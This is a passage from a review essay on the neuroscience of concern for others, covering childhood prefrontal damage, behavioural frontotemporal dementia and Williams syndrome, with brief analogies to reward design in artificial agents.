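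The early-injured patients answered normally when asked whether to lie to save others from physical harm. Taber-Thomas and colleagues take this to mean that the patients appreciate other people's welfare but give it too little weight against their own interests. Alternatively, the patients may have learned the rule about saving people but not learned, or not bothered to apply, the rules about bosses and tax returns. Answers about imaginary scenarios can't distinguish between these explanations.

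The age gradient is better evidence for interrupted learning than a single comparison between children and adults would be. But someone injured at three has also lived with the injury longer than someone injured at fifteen, and may have lost friends, schooling and other people's trust because of it, so some of the difference could come from that history. Individual cases also vary. The man in *Prefrontal damage in childhood and changes in the development of personality*, injured at nine, was impulsive and disinhibited as an adult but retained some insight into his condition.

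### A malformation present from birth

A child injured at 15 months has already had more than a year of ordinary development. *Behavioral effects of congenital ventromedial prefrontal cortex malformation* (Boes, Grafft and colleagues, 2011) describes a boy, B.W., whose left vmPFC formed abnormally before birth. His parents were caring and well educated, and none of his five siblings had behavioural problems.

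B.W. began to steal, lie and fly into rages at six. He sold stolen cookies to his classmates and later persuaded friends to take money from their parents. At 11 he spent a week in hospital after talking about suicide and hearing voices, and while there he bargained for a mobile phone, an electric scooter and his own bedroom. Months later he said he had never meant to hurt himself and had heard no voices. His father once restrained him to protect a sibling, and the next day B.W. crept up behind his father and hit him on the head with a wrench.

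He scored higher than 99.8% of children on a parents' questionnaire about psychopathic tendencies. His score for callous-unemotional traits was 9, while the three siblings the researchers assessed each scored 1. Like the two Iowa adults, he reasoned about moral dilemmas mainly in terms of what would happen to him, and he learned nothing from the gambling game. Yet he knew that hurting someone is worse than breaking a convention. He said one reason not to punch someone in the face is that it hurts them, but when asked why one shouldn't break a swing, he mentioned detention.

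All this is hard to attribute to one patch of cortex. B.W. had epilepsy from the age of four, and his seizures became more frequent as his behaviour got worse. He took several drugs for epilepsy and psychiatric symptoms. When surgeons removed the malformed tissue and part of the temporal lobe, they also found abnormal cells in his left amygdala, which no scan had shown. Boes and colleagues argue that such abnormalities are common in people who have this kind of epilepsy surgery, whereas behaviour like his is very rare. This is a good reason to doubt that the amygdala abnormality alone explains his behaviour, but it might do so in combination with the malformed cortex.

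Boes and colleagues also compared him with two adults who had lesions of similar size and position but behaved nearly normally in everyday life. They suggest that distant brain regions need signals from the vmPFC to develop properly, so a small early fault could have much wider effects than the same fault in an adult.

Doctors missed the malformation on B.W.'s first brain scan and found it only when they reviewed the scan seven years later. A well-behaved child with the same malformation and no seizures would probably never have a scan, so nobody knows how many such children there are.

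### Children who came from a surgical ward

Studies that recruit children because of their lesions, regardless of their behaviour, give a better idea of the usual outcome. *Moral Reasoning in Children with Focal Brain Insults to Frontotemporal Regions* (Chiasson, Elkaim and colleagues, 2017) studied 15 patients aged 8 to 16, nine with frontal lesions and six with temporal ones, recruited through a hospital's neurosurgery department. The researchers matched each patient with a healthy child of the same sex and similar age and parental education.

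The patients gave less mature reasons for their moral choices, scoring 23.5 out of 50 on average, compared with 28.3 for the healthy children. They chose the moral option in an average of 8.9 out of ten everyday dilemmas, compared with 9.8. On a 22-item empathy questionnaire, they or their parents gave about four fewer empathic answers. Their parents reported more behavioural problems overall, but the average was below the level that would concern a clinician. The difference in rule-breaking was small enough to be due to chance.

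These children were much better off than the Iowa patients. Selection is one likely reason, because families whose child recovers well have less need to stay in touch with neurologists. The comparison group in the 2009 series partly addresses this concern, since those patients also had lasting reasons to see doctors and did not become antisocial. But the injuries also differed. Most of the 15 children were diagnosed at six or older, few had damage near the vmPFC, and the study excluded children with severe epilepsy. The children's mild outcomes therefore do not show that the Iowa patients were atypical of infants with large prefrontal lesions.

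A larger study casts more doubt on the importance of location. Chiasson and colleagues cite a 2010 study by Greenham and others of 147 children with focal brain damage of many kinds. Teachers' reports put these children at high risk of social problems, but neither the location nor the side of the damage predicted which children had them. Such problems can include shyness and loneliness, so the finding does not directly concern callousness. But it suggests that a serious early brain injury may harm a child's social life for reasons unrelated to the frontal lobes, such as missed school and anxious parents.

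### Comparison with psychopathy

The 1999 report called the result of early damage "a syndrome resembling psychopathy". The two conditions share a lack of remorse, irresponsibility and a poor response to punishment, but they differ in other ways.

| | Early prefrontal damage | Psychopathy |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Usually poor, with transparent lies and thefts; B.W. could plan | Varies; some people scheme skilfully |
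| Remorse | Little or none in the most severe cases | Little or none |
| Impulsiveness | Severe in six of the seven registry patients | Common, but callous people can be self-controlled |
| Aggression | Mostly sudden, when frustrated | Sudden or in pursuit of a goal |
| Moral understanding | Childlike reasoning; B.W. still knew the basic rules | Usually close to normal |
| Own losses | Little learning from them | Weaker learning than in other offenders |
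| Brain scan | Usually visible damage | Usually looks normal |

Impulsiveness makes the similarity in remorse harder to interpret. A man who hits someone in a sudden rage may regret it for a minute and then forget it, which looks like indifference from outside. J.P. was quick to anger but didn't hold grudges. The registry patients' emotions tended to be unstable, whereas the classic psychopath's are shallow. Low anxiety, which many people associate with psychopaths, was marked in only three of the seven.

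B.W. resembles a psychopath more closely than the others do. He manipulated people over weeks to get what he wanted, and his attack on his father was planned and unemotional. If he is typical of children whose vmPFC forms abnormally, the earliest developmental faults may produce something very close to psychopathy. But he is only one case, he also had epilepsy and a damaged amygdala, and most people with psychopathy have no visible malformation.

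### A fault in learning or in reward

A girl with a normal learning system but no innate reward for other people's happiness would care little about her brother's crying, but she should still learn that shoplifting gets her arrested and that certain decks of cards lose money. She would grow up selfish but prudent, whereas Subject A was both selfish and extremely imprudent. Subject A showed the same problem in the gambling game, where no one else's feelings are involved. A fault in learning from outcomes therefore explains Subject A's behavior better than a missing social reward does.

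The sweating results support this. The loud noise produced the innate reaction, but the patients did not learn to have that reaction before making a bad choice. If sympathy worked the same way, a child could be upset every time a playmate cried and still never come to feel bad at the thought of making one cry. But nobody tested whether the two patients reacted normally to tears, so they may have had a weak social reward as well.

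Subject A's case suggests that the right rewards are not enough for caring to develop. An engineer who copied human rewards perfectly, but gave them to a system that could not connect its choices with their results, might get an agent like her. Its makers would probably notice the fault, because such an agent would also fail at most tasks that require foresight. The high-functioning sociopaths who concern Byrnes, by contrast, are indifferent to other people but still competent.

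B.W. is harder to explain by a general fault in learning. He did badly at the gambling game, but he pursued a phone and a scooter with persistence and some skill. Social rewards may have been weak for him, or he may have had particular trouble learning about outcomes for other people. *Ventromedial prefrontal cortex lesions disrupt learning to reward others* makes the second possibility more plausible. In the patients studied, damage to part of the cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, specifically disrupted their ability to learn which choices would benefit someone else. B.W.'s malformation seems to have reached part of the same area.

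Researchers could help separate the explanations by measuring how children with early prefrontal damage react when someone cries and how they react to a signal that someone is about to cry. A child with a weak social reward should react little to either, while a child with a fault in learning should react to the crying but not to the signal.

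## Frontotemporal dementia and the loss of empathy

Children with early frontal injuries may never come to care much about others, whereas people with behavioural variant frontotemporal dementia (bvFTD) can stop caring after decades of doing so. For example, a man who nursed his mother through cancer may show no concern when his wife finds a lump in her breast. The disease usually begins between 45 and 65, and it changes people's character well before it seriously harms their memory.

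In bvFTD, nerve cells die early in the anterior insula, which registers the state of the body, and in the anterior cingulate cortex. Neuroscientists call these regions and their connections the salience network, because it helps people notice what matters to them. In 2009 William Seeley and colleagues showed that the pattern of shrinkage closely matches this network in healthy people. The vmPFC, the neighbouring orbitofrontal cortex and the front of the temporal lobes also degenerate.

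Neurologists diagnose possible bvFTD when a patient has at least three of six features: disinhibition, apathy, loss of sympathy or empathy, compulsive behaviour, changed eating habits, and poor planning with relatively good memory. *Primary empathy deficits in frontotemporal dementia* describes the loss of empathy as an early symptom. But a patient can be diagnosed without losing empathy, because any three features are enough. Studies that find low empathy in bvFTD are partly circular, since many of the patients were diagnosed partly because they had low empathy.

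Most cases of frontotemporal dementia have no known cause. Mutations in one of three genes, C9orf72, GRN or MAPT, account for roughly a fifth of cases, though estimates vary by country and clinic. C9orf72 mutations are the most common of the three in Europe and North America, at about a tenth of all cases. A carrier's child has a 50% chance of inheriting the mutation.

### Offences before and after diagnosis

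Some patients come to the attention of the police before they see a neurologist. Liljegren, Naasan and colleagues (2015), in *Criminal Behavior in Frontotemporal Dementia and Alzheimer Disease*, searched the notes of 2,397 patients at a San Francisco memory clinic for words such as "arrest", "shoplifting" and "trespass". Of 171 patients with bvFTD, 64 (37%) had done something criminal since becoming ill, compared with 42 of 545 patients (8%) with Alzheimer's disease. Criminal behavior was the first sign of illness in 14% of the bvFTD patients and 2% of the Alzheimer's patients.

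"Criminal" here includes even breaches of decorum that could lead to legal trouble, such as urinating in public. Among the bvFTD patients, 25 had stolen something and about 6% had been violent, about half of those only verbally. One woman enjoyed emptying bags of rubbish from a moving car and watching each piece bounce. Another patient kept asking strangers for their phone numbers and told the police he felt no remorse. By contrast, an 83-year-old woman with Alzheimer's disease broke the law out of concern for others when she wheeled a trolley of groceries out of a shop without paying, wanting to take them to a food bank across the street.

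Smaller studies found even higher rates. Liljegren and colleagues cite one from 2005 in which Mario Mendez and others reported "acquired sociopathy" in more than half of 28 bvFTD patients and in 7% of Alzheimer's patients. Schroeter, Žuvela and Szabo (2025), in *Criminal minds in dementia*, pooled 14 studies and found average rates of criminal behaviour of 53% for bvFTD and 12% for Alzheimer's disease. The bvFTD average comes from only six studies with 339 patients and weights small and large clinics equally. The comparison is more reliable in studies that assessed both diseases in the same way, where the odds of criminal behaviour were about eight times as high in bvFTD. Most of the offences were minor.

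Misdiagnosis is unlikely to explain the difference. *Association of Neuropathologically Confirmed Frontotemporal Dementia and Alzheimer Disease* also found more criminal behaviour in patients with frontotemporal dementia than in those with Alzheimer's disease. Pathologists had confirmed the diagnoses of all 220 Swedish patients in the study after death.

Schroeter and colleagues describe data from Finnish police registers. In the four years before diagnosis, people with frontotemporal dementia offended more than the general population. After diagnosis, their offending fell by up to half, to no more than that of other Finns. The drop is puzzling because the disease only gets worse, so their sympathy is unlikely to have returned. More probably, families stopped them driving and watched them more closely, and growing apathy kept them at home. Offending therefore depends on opportunity and energy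 as well as on concern for others.

### Callousness, disinhibition and apathy

Suppose a woman falls in the kitchen and her husband, who has bvFTD, reacts badly. If he is apathetic, he stays in his chair, as he would if his own dinner were burning. If he is disinhibited, he may laugh or make a rude remark about her weight, and then help her up. If he has become callous, he walks around her to get his dinner. Many patients have a mixture of the three, and an outsider who sees only one incident will struggle to tell them apart.

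*An Evidence-Based Review of the Psychopathology of Frontotemporal Dementia* reports that apathy is the most common first symptom and that clinicians often mistake it for depression. Families could just as easily mistake it for coldness.

Strong emotions can also look like callousness. Hua, Sible and colleagues (2018) write in *Enhanced Positive Emotional Reactivity Undermines Empathy in Behavioral Variant Frontotemporal Dementia* that most patients become less sensitive to negative emotional cues, but some become more sensitive to positive ones. A patient who giggles at a funeral may be reacting too strongly to something funny as well as too weakly to the grief around him.

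Individual cases suggest disinhibition can't explain everything. One man in his early fifties hit a van full of passengers and drove on. He remembered the accident and knew leaving was wrong, but had not felt the need to stop. He also showed no reaction to his mother's death and did not visit his wife when she was in hospital with blood clots. It is hard to see what impulse he was failing to restrain, though apathy may have kept him from the hospital. Another patient, who had grabbed a woman's buttocks, said he couldn't restrain himself, which fits disinhibition much better.

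Liljegren and colleagues mainly emphasise lost restraint. They suggest that bvFTD patients may understand what they are doing but lack the brain circuitry to stop themselves. This is plausible for much of the theft and sexual behaviour. It would also explain why patients seldom resemble the scheming type of psychopath, since manipulating someone for weeks takes patience and planning.

### What patients know about right and wrong

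The patients in Mendez's 2005 study of acquired sociopathy generally knew that what they had done was wrong. Some claimed to feel remorse but did not act on it or show concern about the consequences.

Mendez, Anderson and Shapira (2005), in *An Investigation of Moral Judgement in Frontotemporal Dementia*, tested moral knowledge more formally in 26 patients with mild frontotemporal dementia, 26 with Alzheimer's disease and 26 healthy people. Each participant rated 24 acts, such as ignoring a hungry stranger or selling someone a defective car, from 1 (not wrong) to 4 (severely wrong). The average totals were 62 for the frontotemporal dementia group, 66 for the Alzheimer's group and 64 for the healthy group, differences small enough to be due to chance.

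A similar total is weaker evidence of intact knowledge than it seems, because a patient who randomly rated half of the acts 2 and the other half 3 would score 60. To show that patients still know which acts are worse, researchers would have to compare the ratings act by act.

Mendez and colleagues also presented two dilemmas about a runaway trolley that is about to kill five workmen. In one, the participant can save them by hitting a switch that sends the trolley towards a single workman. Most people in every group said they would hit the switch. In the other, the only way to save the five is to push a large stranger off a footbridge into the trolley's path. Fifteen of the 26 patients with frontotemporal dementia said they would push him, compared with six of the Alzheimer's patients and five of the healthy people. The fifteen explained that this would save more lives, and showed no discomfort.

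These answers resemble those of Koenigs's patients with vmPFC damage and are just as ambiguous. The lack of discomfort is more informative, but Mendez and colleagues observed it only informally.

Later research suggests that part of the patients' moral understanding is damaged too. *Moral decision-making in patients with neurodegenerative diseases*, a review from 2026, reports that bvFTD patients often regard accidental harm as intentional and attempted harm as permissible. If a woman puts what she thinks is poison in a colleague's coffee but it turns out to be sugar, a patient may see nothing wrong with what she did. He can probably still say that poisoning people is wrong, but he has trouble taking her intention into account.

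### Responses to another person's pain

Most research on empathy in bvFTD relies on questionnaires and laboratory tasks. In *Affective Empathy in Behavioral Variant Frontotemporal Dementia*, Carr and Mendez (2018) pooled ten studies and found that patients scored about one standard deviation below healthy people on affective empathy. If scores follow a bell curve, the average patient scores lower than roughly five in six healthy people. The difference was slightly larger for empathic concern, the questionnaire scale that comes closest to measuring caring. These effects are large, but some patients still score as well as many healthy people.

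Lindberg, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Altered Empathy Processing in Frontotemporal Dementia*, looked for the same loss in brain activity. They scanned 28 bvFTD patients and 28 healthy people while showing them photographs of a needle pricking a hand or a cotton bud touching it. Before each picture, participants read the question "What is the hand feeling?" The researchers subtracted the brain's response to the cotton bud from its response to the needle.

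Twelve areas responded more to the needle in the healthy group, but only two did in the patients. The patients' response was weaker in regions that earlier studies had linked to affective empathy, but not in those linked to cognitive empathy. Patients with weaker responses tended to get lower ratings for empathic concern from people who knew them well (a correlation of 0.50).

The connection to everyday concern is uncertain. The margin of error on that correlation runs from 0.06 to 0.78. The patients rated their own concern slightly higher than the healthy people rated theirs, which fits the poor insight typical of the disease. More surprisingly, people who knew the patients rated their concern at 3.14 on average, almost the same as the healthy people's rating of themselves (3.11). The questionnaire therefore did not clearly show that the patients as a group had lost concern for others. The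 experiment also did not measure how patients responded to their own pain, so the weak response could be part of a general dulling of emotion.

Other studies have compared empathy with the amount of tissue lost in each brain region. In 2006 Katherine Rankin and colleagues studied 123 patients with various degenerative diseases and found that those with less empathy had lost more tissue in several areas on the right side of the brain, especially in the temporal lobe. The 2026 review links low empathic concern to shrinkage of the orbitofrontal cortex, the amygdala and a region next to the anterior cingulate.

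These correlations can't show which of the regions matters for empathy, because bvFTD tends to shrink them together. Damage to the amygdala may not contribute to the loss of empathy, since SM remained friendly without hers.

### Relatives who no longer recognise the person

Families often say that someone with bvFTD has become a different person. In *Neurodegeneration and Identity* (2015), the psychologist Nina Strohminger and the philosopher Shaun Nichols investigated which changes give people this impression. They recruited 248 family members and friends of patients through online support groups. Seventy-six of the patients had frontotemporal dementia, 114 had Alzheimer's disease and 58 had amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), the most common form of motor neurone disease. The ALS patients served as a comparison group because ALS mainly affects movement. About three-quarters of the respondents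 described a spouse or partner.

Participants rated how much the patient had changed on 64 traits since falling ill. Strohminger and Nichols used the 15 traits that other volunteers had judged most relevant to morality, including honesty, loyalty and compassion, and the 15 judged least relevant, including curiosity and humour. Four more questions, such as whether the patient ever seemed like a stranger, measured perceived identity.

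Respondents reported the most identity change in frontotemporal dementia and the least in motor neurone disease, although the three diseases interfered with daily life about equally. Moral change was by far the best predictor of identity change. When other changes were equal, respondents who reported one standard deviation more moral change reported 0.73 standard deviations more identity change. Language problems had a small effect (0.15), while memory loss, depression and changes in the non-moral traits had no measurable effect.

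Moral change was also the only significant predictor among the Alzheimer's patients alone, with an effect a little above 0.5. The estimate for memory loss in that group was 0.28. With only 114 patients, this estimate could reflect chance or a real effect that the study was too small to confirm.

The study measures observers' judgments, which are easy to overinterpret. The same person rated both the patient's morals and the patient's identity, often after years of exhausting care. A wife who feels hurt and abandoned may rate her husband poorly on every moral trait and also say he seems like a stranger. The moral traits included obedience and purity, which have little to do with caring. When Strohminger and Nichols analysed frontotemporal dementia separately, they counted apathy and disinhibition as moral symptoms along with reduced empathy, so the very strong effect they found (0.80) can't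 be attributed to callousness in particular.

Critics also question whether such answers are about identity. People say "he's a different person since the divorce" without believing that someone has replaced him. They may only mean that he has changed a great deal, or for the worse. In a 2015 experiment by the philosopher Kevin Tobia, people were more inclined to say that Phineas Gage was no longer the same man if he had become cruel than if he had become kind. *The moral self and moral duties*, a follow-up from 2020, argues that similarity can't explain all the findings, but acknowledges that its design could not fully separate similarity from identity.

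In *Who am I?*, El Haj, Kapogiannis and Boutoleau-Bretonnière (2022) asked bvFTD patients to complete sentences beginning "I am". The patients gave fewer statements than healthy people, but divided them in similar proportions between their bodies, their social lives and their psychological traits. A husband may seem like a stranger to his wife even though his picture of himself has become less detailed but otherwise stayed much the same.

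### Large damage from a single gene

A woman who has been kind for forty years can still become indifferent when her brain tissue degenerates, so a lifetime of practice evidently does not guarantee that caring will last. As with vmPFC damage, she may have lost the value itself or only its influence on her behavior. The patients' weak response to the needle pictures fits a loss of feeling somewhat better than a loss of influence on behavior.

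However, bvFTD is poor evidence that a small change is enough. By the time most patients join a study, the disease has damaged several brain regions and is still spreading. The earliest stage would be more informative, because behaviour can change while an ordinary brain scan still looks normal. In 2006 Seeley and colleagues examined patients' brains after death and found about three-quarters fewer von Economo neurons, a scarce type of large, spindle-shaped cell, in the anterior cingulate cortex. If empathy depends heavily on these cells, losing a very small amount of tissue could have a large effect. But counts after death can't show how many of these cells a patient still had when their empathy first declined.

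The damage may also affect both innate drives and learning, which Byrnes separates. In 2011 Olivier Piguet and colleagues reported that in bvFTD the hypothalamus shrinks as well as the cortex, particularly in patients with severe eating problems. A patient could therefore have weaker innate rewards, weaker learned links to them, or both.

Single-gene cases are weaker evidence that the human value generator is fragile than they may appear. GRN mutations roughly halve the supply of a protein that helps to keep cells healthy, and MAPT mutations affect tau, a protein that forms clumps in dying neurons. In C9orf72, a short stretch of DNA repeats hundreds or thousands of times. None of these genes is known to specify a reward for other people's happiness. Carriers have the mutation from conception, yet most seem to grow up with ordinary concern for others and keep it for decades. The disease then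 kills many cells, which is more like a computer's hardware slowly failing than like a programmer entering a wrong number in a reward function.

In families with these mutations, researchers can identify carriers before they become ill and so study the earliest losses. In *Examining empathy deficits across familial forms of frontotemporal dementia*, Foster, Russell and colleagues (2022) studied empathy in GENFI, an international cohort of such families. Testing and scanning the same carriers every year or two could show how much brain tissue they have lost by the time their concern for others begins to fade.

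## Williams syndrome and excessive sociability

Psychopathy, early frontal injuries and dementia can all leave people with too little concern for others. People with Williams syndrome have something closer to the opposite problem. They tend to be warm, affectionate and eager to talk to anyone, including strangers, and their parents often rate them as unusually empathic. The syndrome results from the loss of about 26 neighbouring genes from one of the two copies of chromosome 7, at position 7q11.23. Estimates of its frequency range from 1 in 7,500 to 1 in 20,000 people.

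The missing genes affect much more than sociability. Most people with the syndrome have a mild to moderate intellectual disability. They usually talk better than their other abilities would suggest but struggle with spatial tasks such as drawing. Many also have phobias and general anxiety, though few are anxious about meeting people. *Altered White Matter and microRNA Expression in a Murine Model* notes that many are socially isolated despite their friendliness.

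Williams syndrome has a big advantage over psychopathy as evidence about sensitivity, because a genetic test identifies it. Researchers can therefore start with people who have the genetic deletion and see how they turn out. According to *The sociability spectrum*, nearly everyone with the deletion shows its social effects.

### Liking people, feeling with them and helping them

Suppose a young man with Williams syndrome sees a stranger crying at a bus stop and goes over to hug her. He may want contact, which is a social appetite. He may be upset because she is, which is affective empathy. Or he may want her to feel better and have some idea of how to help, which is effective concern. Effective concern requires understanding as well as a motive, because a woman who has just been attacked may find a stranger's hug terrifying.

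Some experimental evidence suggests that people with Williams syndrome care about others as well as enjoying their company. *The role of social motivation in sharing and fairness* (Foti, Costanzo and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier study in which an experimenter pretended to have hurt a knee. Children with Williams syndrome offered more comfort than typically developing children or children with Down syndrome. The comparison with Down syndrome makes intellectual disability a less likely explanation. But comforting someone is also a chance to touch and talk to them, which children with Williams syndrome enjoy anyway.

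The same study shows that children can want to help more than their behavior suggests. Children in every group helped pick up beads that the experimenter had spilled. But when the experimenter asked for help folding a toy tunnel, the children with Williams syndrome helped less than typically developing children did, probably because folding it takes spatial skill.

Foti and colleagues ran two experiments with participants from Italy. The first compared 17 people with Williams syndrome, aged 22 on average, with 20 six-year-olds of similar mental age. Each participant received six candies and could leave some for a child they would not meet. At first both groups gave similar amounts. They then watched an adult give away either one candy or five, and chose again. After either demonstration, the six-year-olds became less generous and the people with Williams syndrome became more generous.

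Foti and colleagues conclude that social motivation is enough to produce generous sharing. The participants with Williams syndrome gave more even after watching a stingy adult, so they were not copying the amount. But they may have understood that the adult wanted them to give something and been keen to please, which would be closer to Byrnes's Approval Reward than to sympathy. Practice could also have played a part, because the first choice always came before the demonstrations.

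In the second experiment, participants could accept a division of candy between themselves and a puppet or pull a handle so that neither got any. People with Williams syndrome, like the six-year-olds, rejected offers of one candy for themselves and four for the puppet more often than equal offers, although Foti and colleagues had expected them to accept. They accepted offers that gave them four and the puppet one. Under the formula that Krajbich's team applied to patients with vmPFC damage, a person should reject getting one candy to the puppet's four if their envy weight is above one third, but should reject getting four to the puppet's one only if their guilt weight is above four thirds. The game is therefore a poor test of whether people with Williams syndrome mind having more than others. It does show that they are not so eager to please that they accept any offer.

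Brain scans do not clearly show that people with Williams syndrome share other people's sadness especially strongly. *Reward circuitry dysfunction in psychiatric and neurodevelopmental disorders and genetic syndromes* describes a study in which their amygdala responded less than usual to sad faces. SM's case suggests that this is only weak evidence against heightened empathy.

Friendship requires social skills as well as warmth. *Friendships in Children with Williams Syndrome* describes children who seek out contact but have trouble keeping up a two-sided conversation, partly because they rely on stock phrases. They can often match faces that express the same emotion, but most studies find that they have difficulty recognizing when another person believes something false. A girl with this difficulty may see that her friend is cross without realizing that the friend wrongly thinks she was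 left out on purpose. *Autistic Traits, Pragmatic Difficulties, and Adaptive Outcomes in Williams Syndrome* adds that some people with the syndrome have social difficulties that overlap with the criteria for autism.

### Strangers and danger

*Promoting social plasticity in developmental disorders with non-invasive brain stimulation techniques* reports that people with Williams syndrome choose to approach untrustworthy-looking faces more often than other people their age do, which puts them at risk when they are unsupervised. One possible explanation for this tendency is an unusual lack of fear, like SM's.

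Researchers have also proposed that people with the syndrome might have an unusually strong drive for contact, react more strongly to emotion, or feel an ordinary wish to approach but be unable to hold it back because of differences in their frontal lobes. These explanations are compatible, and the evidence does not clearly favour one. *Oxytocin, vasopressin, and Williams syndrome* describes a reduced sensitivity to social signs of fear. But *Preserved search asymmetry in the detection of fearful faces among neutral faces* finds that a frightened face still stands out to people with the syndrome in a crowd of neutral ones, as it ordinarily does. They may notice the frightened face but not treat it as a reason for caution. Reactions to frightened faces are also a poor guide to how people react to dangerous strangers, who are more likely to be smiling.

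In Byrnes's formula, the closest match would be a friend-or-enemy signal, *f*, that is positive for nearly everyone. Strangers' happiness and attention would then feel good. This would explain warmth without wariness, but not why someone would seek out company, which seems to need a separate reward for contact. *Social feedback enhances learning in Williams syndrome* is consistent with a stronger reward from other people's reactions, but either *f* or a separate reward for contact could produce that.

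### The search for the responsible gene

Most people with Williams syndrome have lost the whole region, but about 5% have smaller deletions. These cases suggest that a gene called GTF2I, whose protein switches many other genes on or off, contributes to the excessive sociability. *The sociability spectrum* describes people whose deletions spared GTF2I and who were not hypersociable. Based on people with shorter deletions and normal IQ, *Role of Splice Variants of Gtf2i* concludes that the gene contributes to the unusual social behaviour but not to the spatial difficulties.

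Differences in intelligence complicate this inference. Lucy Osborne, a geneticist at the University of Toronto, told The Transmitter that people whose deletions spare GTF2I score about 20 IQ points higher on average. Someone who has lost the gene may therefore approach strangers partly because he understands less about them. Osborne raised a similar doubt about mice with only one working copy of the gene. They stay interested in a new mouse for longer than usual, but this might be because they don't remember having met it. *Role of Splice Variants of Gtf2i* reports normal learning and memory in such mice, which partly addresses this doubt.

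Other mouse experiments also support a role for GTF2I. In *Deletion of Gtf2i via Systemic Administration of AAV-PHP.eB Virus Increases Social Behavior*, researchers used a virus to delete the gene, and the mice became more sociable. *Extensive characterization of a Williams syndrome murine model* reports that restoring a neighbouring gene, Gtf2ird1, did not reduce sociability in mice that lacked the whole region. But GTF2I is unlikely to be the whole explanation. *Exome sequencing of 85 Williams–Beuren syndrome cases rules out coding variation* looked for variants in the protein-coding parts of the genes of people with the deletion, and found none that explained why they differ from one another in social behaviour.

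In 2019 the neuroscientist Boaz Barak and colleagues deleted both copies of the gene Gtf2i in mice, but only in the excitatory neurons of the forebrain. These mice spent longer in close contact with other mice and more strongly preferred a stranger to an object. They were also more anxious in open spaces. In their cortex, 70% of the genes that had become less active help to make or maintain myelin, the fatty insulation that speeds signals along nerve fibres. The mice had fewer myelin-producing cells, thinner myelin and slower signals between the two halves of the brain, even though the myelin-producing cells still had the gene.

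Two drugs returned the mice's social preference to normal. The first, 4-aminopyridine, speeds up signals in nerve fibres without repairing the myelin, and it worked soon after the mice received it. The second, clemastine, is an old allergy medicine that encourages myelin-producing cells to mature, and the mice took it for two weeks. The quick effect of 4-aminopyridine suggests that the excess sociability depended on how the brain was working at the time rather than being fixed by abnormal development.

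People with Williams syndrome lose one copy of the gene in every cell, rather than both copies in some cells, so Barak and colleagues also tested mice with one copy throughout the body. These mice too had thinner myelin and a stronger social preference. The researchers also found thinner myelin in brain tissue from people with the syndrome, but they had samples from only three people. Their main test of clemastine did not include ordinary mice on the drug, so the drug might make any mouse less interested in company. The experiment measured social appetite, through time spent near a stranger, and does not show whether the mice cared more about one another.

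The neurons that lost the gene were mostly in the cortex and hippocampus, which Byrnes assigns to the learning system. If he is right about that division, an animal can become much more sociable without any direct change to the innate drives in its hypothalamus. An unusually strong social drive in a person would then not be good evidence of an unusually strong innate reward.

### Two trials of clemastine

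Barak's laboratory has since helped take clemastine into a clinical trial in Israel. The registry entry, *Clemastine Treatment in Individuals With Williams Syndrome* (2023), lists a planned enrollment of 30 participants. They first take the drug knowingly, and then a random selection switch to a placebo without being told. This design could make an effective drug look ineffective, because any new myelin may outlast the treatment and people who stop taking the drug could keep their gains. The research directory Tundra Space lists the trial as closed to new participants, with completion due in July 2026.

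A second trial, at Qilu Hospital in China, aims to enrol 50 children aged three to six, according to *Clemastine Fumarate for Treating Neurodevelopmental Delays in Williams Syndrome*. Neither team appears to have published results by early October 2026. The trials would be especially informative if they showed whether the drug makes people warier of strangers without making them less ready to comfort someone who is hurt. If people became both warier and less ready to comfort, much of their comforting may have come from a liking for contact.

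### One, two and three copies

Some people have three copies of the same region instead of the usual two. This duplication provides a natural test of whether sociability rises and falls with the number of copies. *The sociability spectrum* estimates that the duplication occurs in about 1 in 20,000 people and that Williams syndrome is twice as common.

| Copies of the region | People | Mice with altered Gtf2i alone |
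|---|---|---|
| One | Approach strangers readily; little social anxiety but many phobias | More sociable |
| Two | Typical | Typical |
| Three | Delayed speech; more separation anxiety and often social inhibition | More distressed when separated from their mothers, but no less sociable |

Mervis, Dida and colleagues (2012), in *Duplication of GTF2I Results in Separation Anxiety in Mice and Humans*, found separation anxiety disorder in 30% of children aged 4 to 12 with the duplication, compared with fewer than 5% of children with Williams syndrome and fewer than 5% of children in general. Mouse pups with extra copies of only Gtf2i were also more distressed when separated from their mothers than pups with one or two copies.

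Social anxiety is less consistent. Earlier work found it in about half of children with the duplication. In *7q11.23 Microduplication Syndrome*, more than three-quarters of the children had some anxiety disorder, but none met the full criteria for social phobia. Several were socially inhibited, and some showed signs of social disinhibition instead. Doctors tend to discover the duplication in children who already have problems, so carriers who are doing well are probably missing from these figures.

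The mouse experiments do not support a simple relationship between the number of copies of GTF2I and sociability, even though losing and gaining copies have opposite effects in people. *Consistent hypersocial behavior in mice carrying a deletion of Gtf2i* found that losing a copy made mice more sociable but that gaining one did not make them less so. Separation distress, however, rises with extra copies but is not clearly lower than usual with only one. The contrast in people may therefore depend on several genes in the region, or on two separate traits that each respond to changes in copy number in only one direction.

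As far as these studies show, the duplication doesn't cause callousness either. A boy who clings to his mother and is too frightened to speak to his classmates may still care a great deal about all of them.

### Friendly dogs

The same stretch of DNA may have helped make dogs friendlier than wolves. In 2017 Bridgett vonHoldt and colleagues compared how dogs and hand-reared wolves behaved towards people and looked for differences in the part of their genome that corresponds to the Williams region. *Dog10K* summarises their finding that structural variants in this region, particularly in GTF2I and GTF2IRD1, may contribute to the difference in behaviour.

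The behavioural tests involved fewer than 30 animals. Dogs and wolves also differ in many other genes, so a variant that is common in dogs and rare in wolves will tend to correlate with friendliness whether or not it causes it. The dog variants are mostly inserted pieces of DNA rather than the loss of a whole region, so dogs do not have a canine version of Williams syndrome. *Canine hyper-sociability structural variants associated with altered three-dimensional chromatin state* (Tandon, Kubinyi and colleagues, 2024) links these variants to changes in how the DNA folds, which can affect the activity of nearby genes. *WBSCR Locus* emphasises another gene in the area, GALNT17, so GTF2I may not be the most important one in dogs.

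If the link is real, breeding can alter an animal's interest in people through a genomic region that also affects human sociability. But a dog that is friendlier to people may be no more concerned for their welfare.

### Too much of a social drive

Losing one copy of a few dozen genes changes how nearly every person with Williams syndrome treats strangers, and a single gene may be responsible for most of the effect. Human sociability is therefore quite sensitive to small genetic changes. Yet people with the syndrome still want recognisably human things. They comfort people who are hurt, share about as much as children of the same mental age and object to getting less than someone else. Their friendliness is poorly calibrated because they extend it to people who might harm them and often cannot turn it into lasting friendships.

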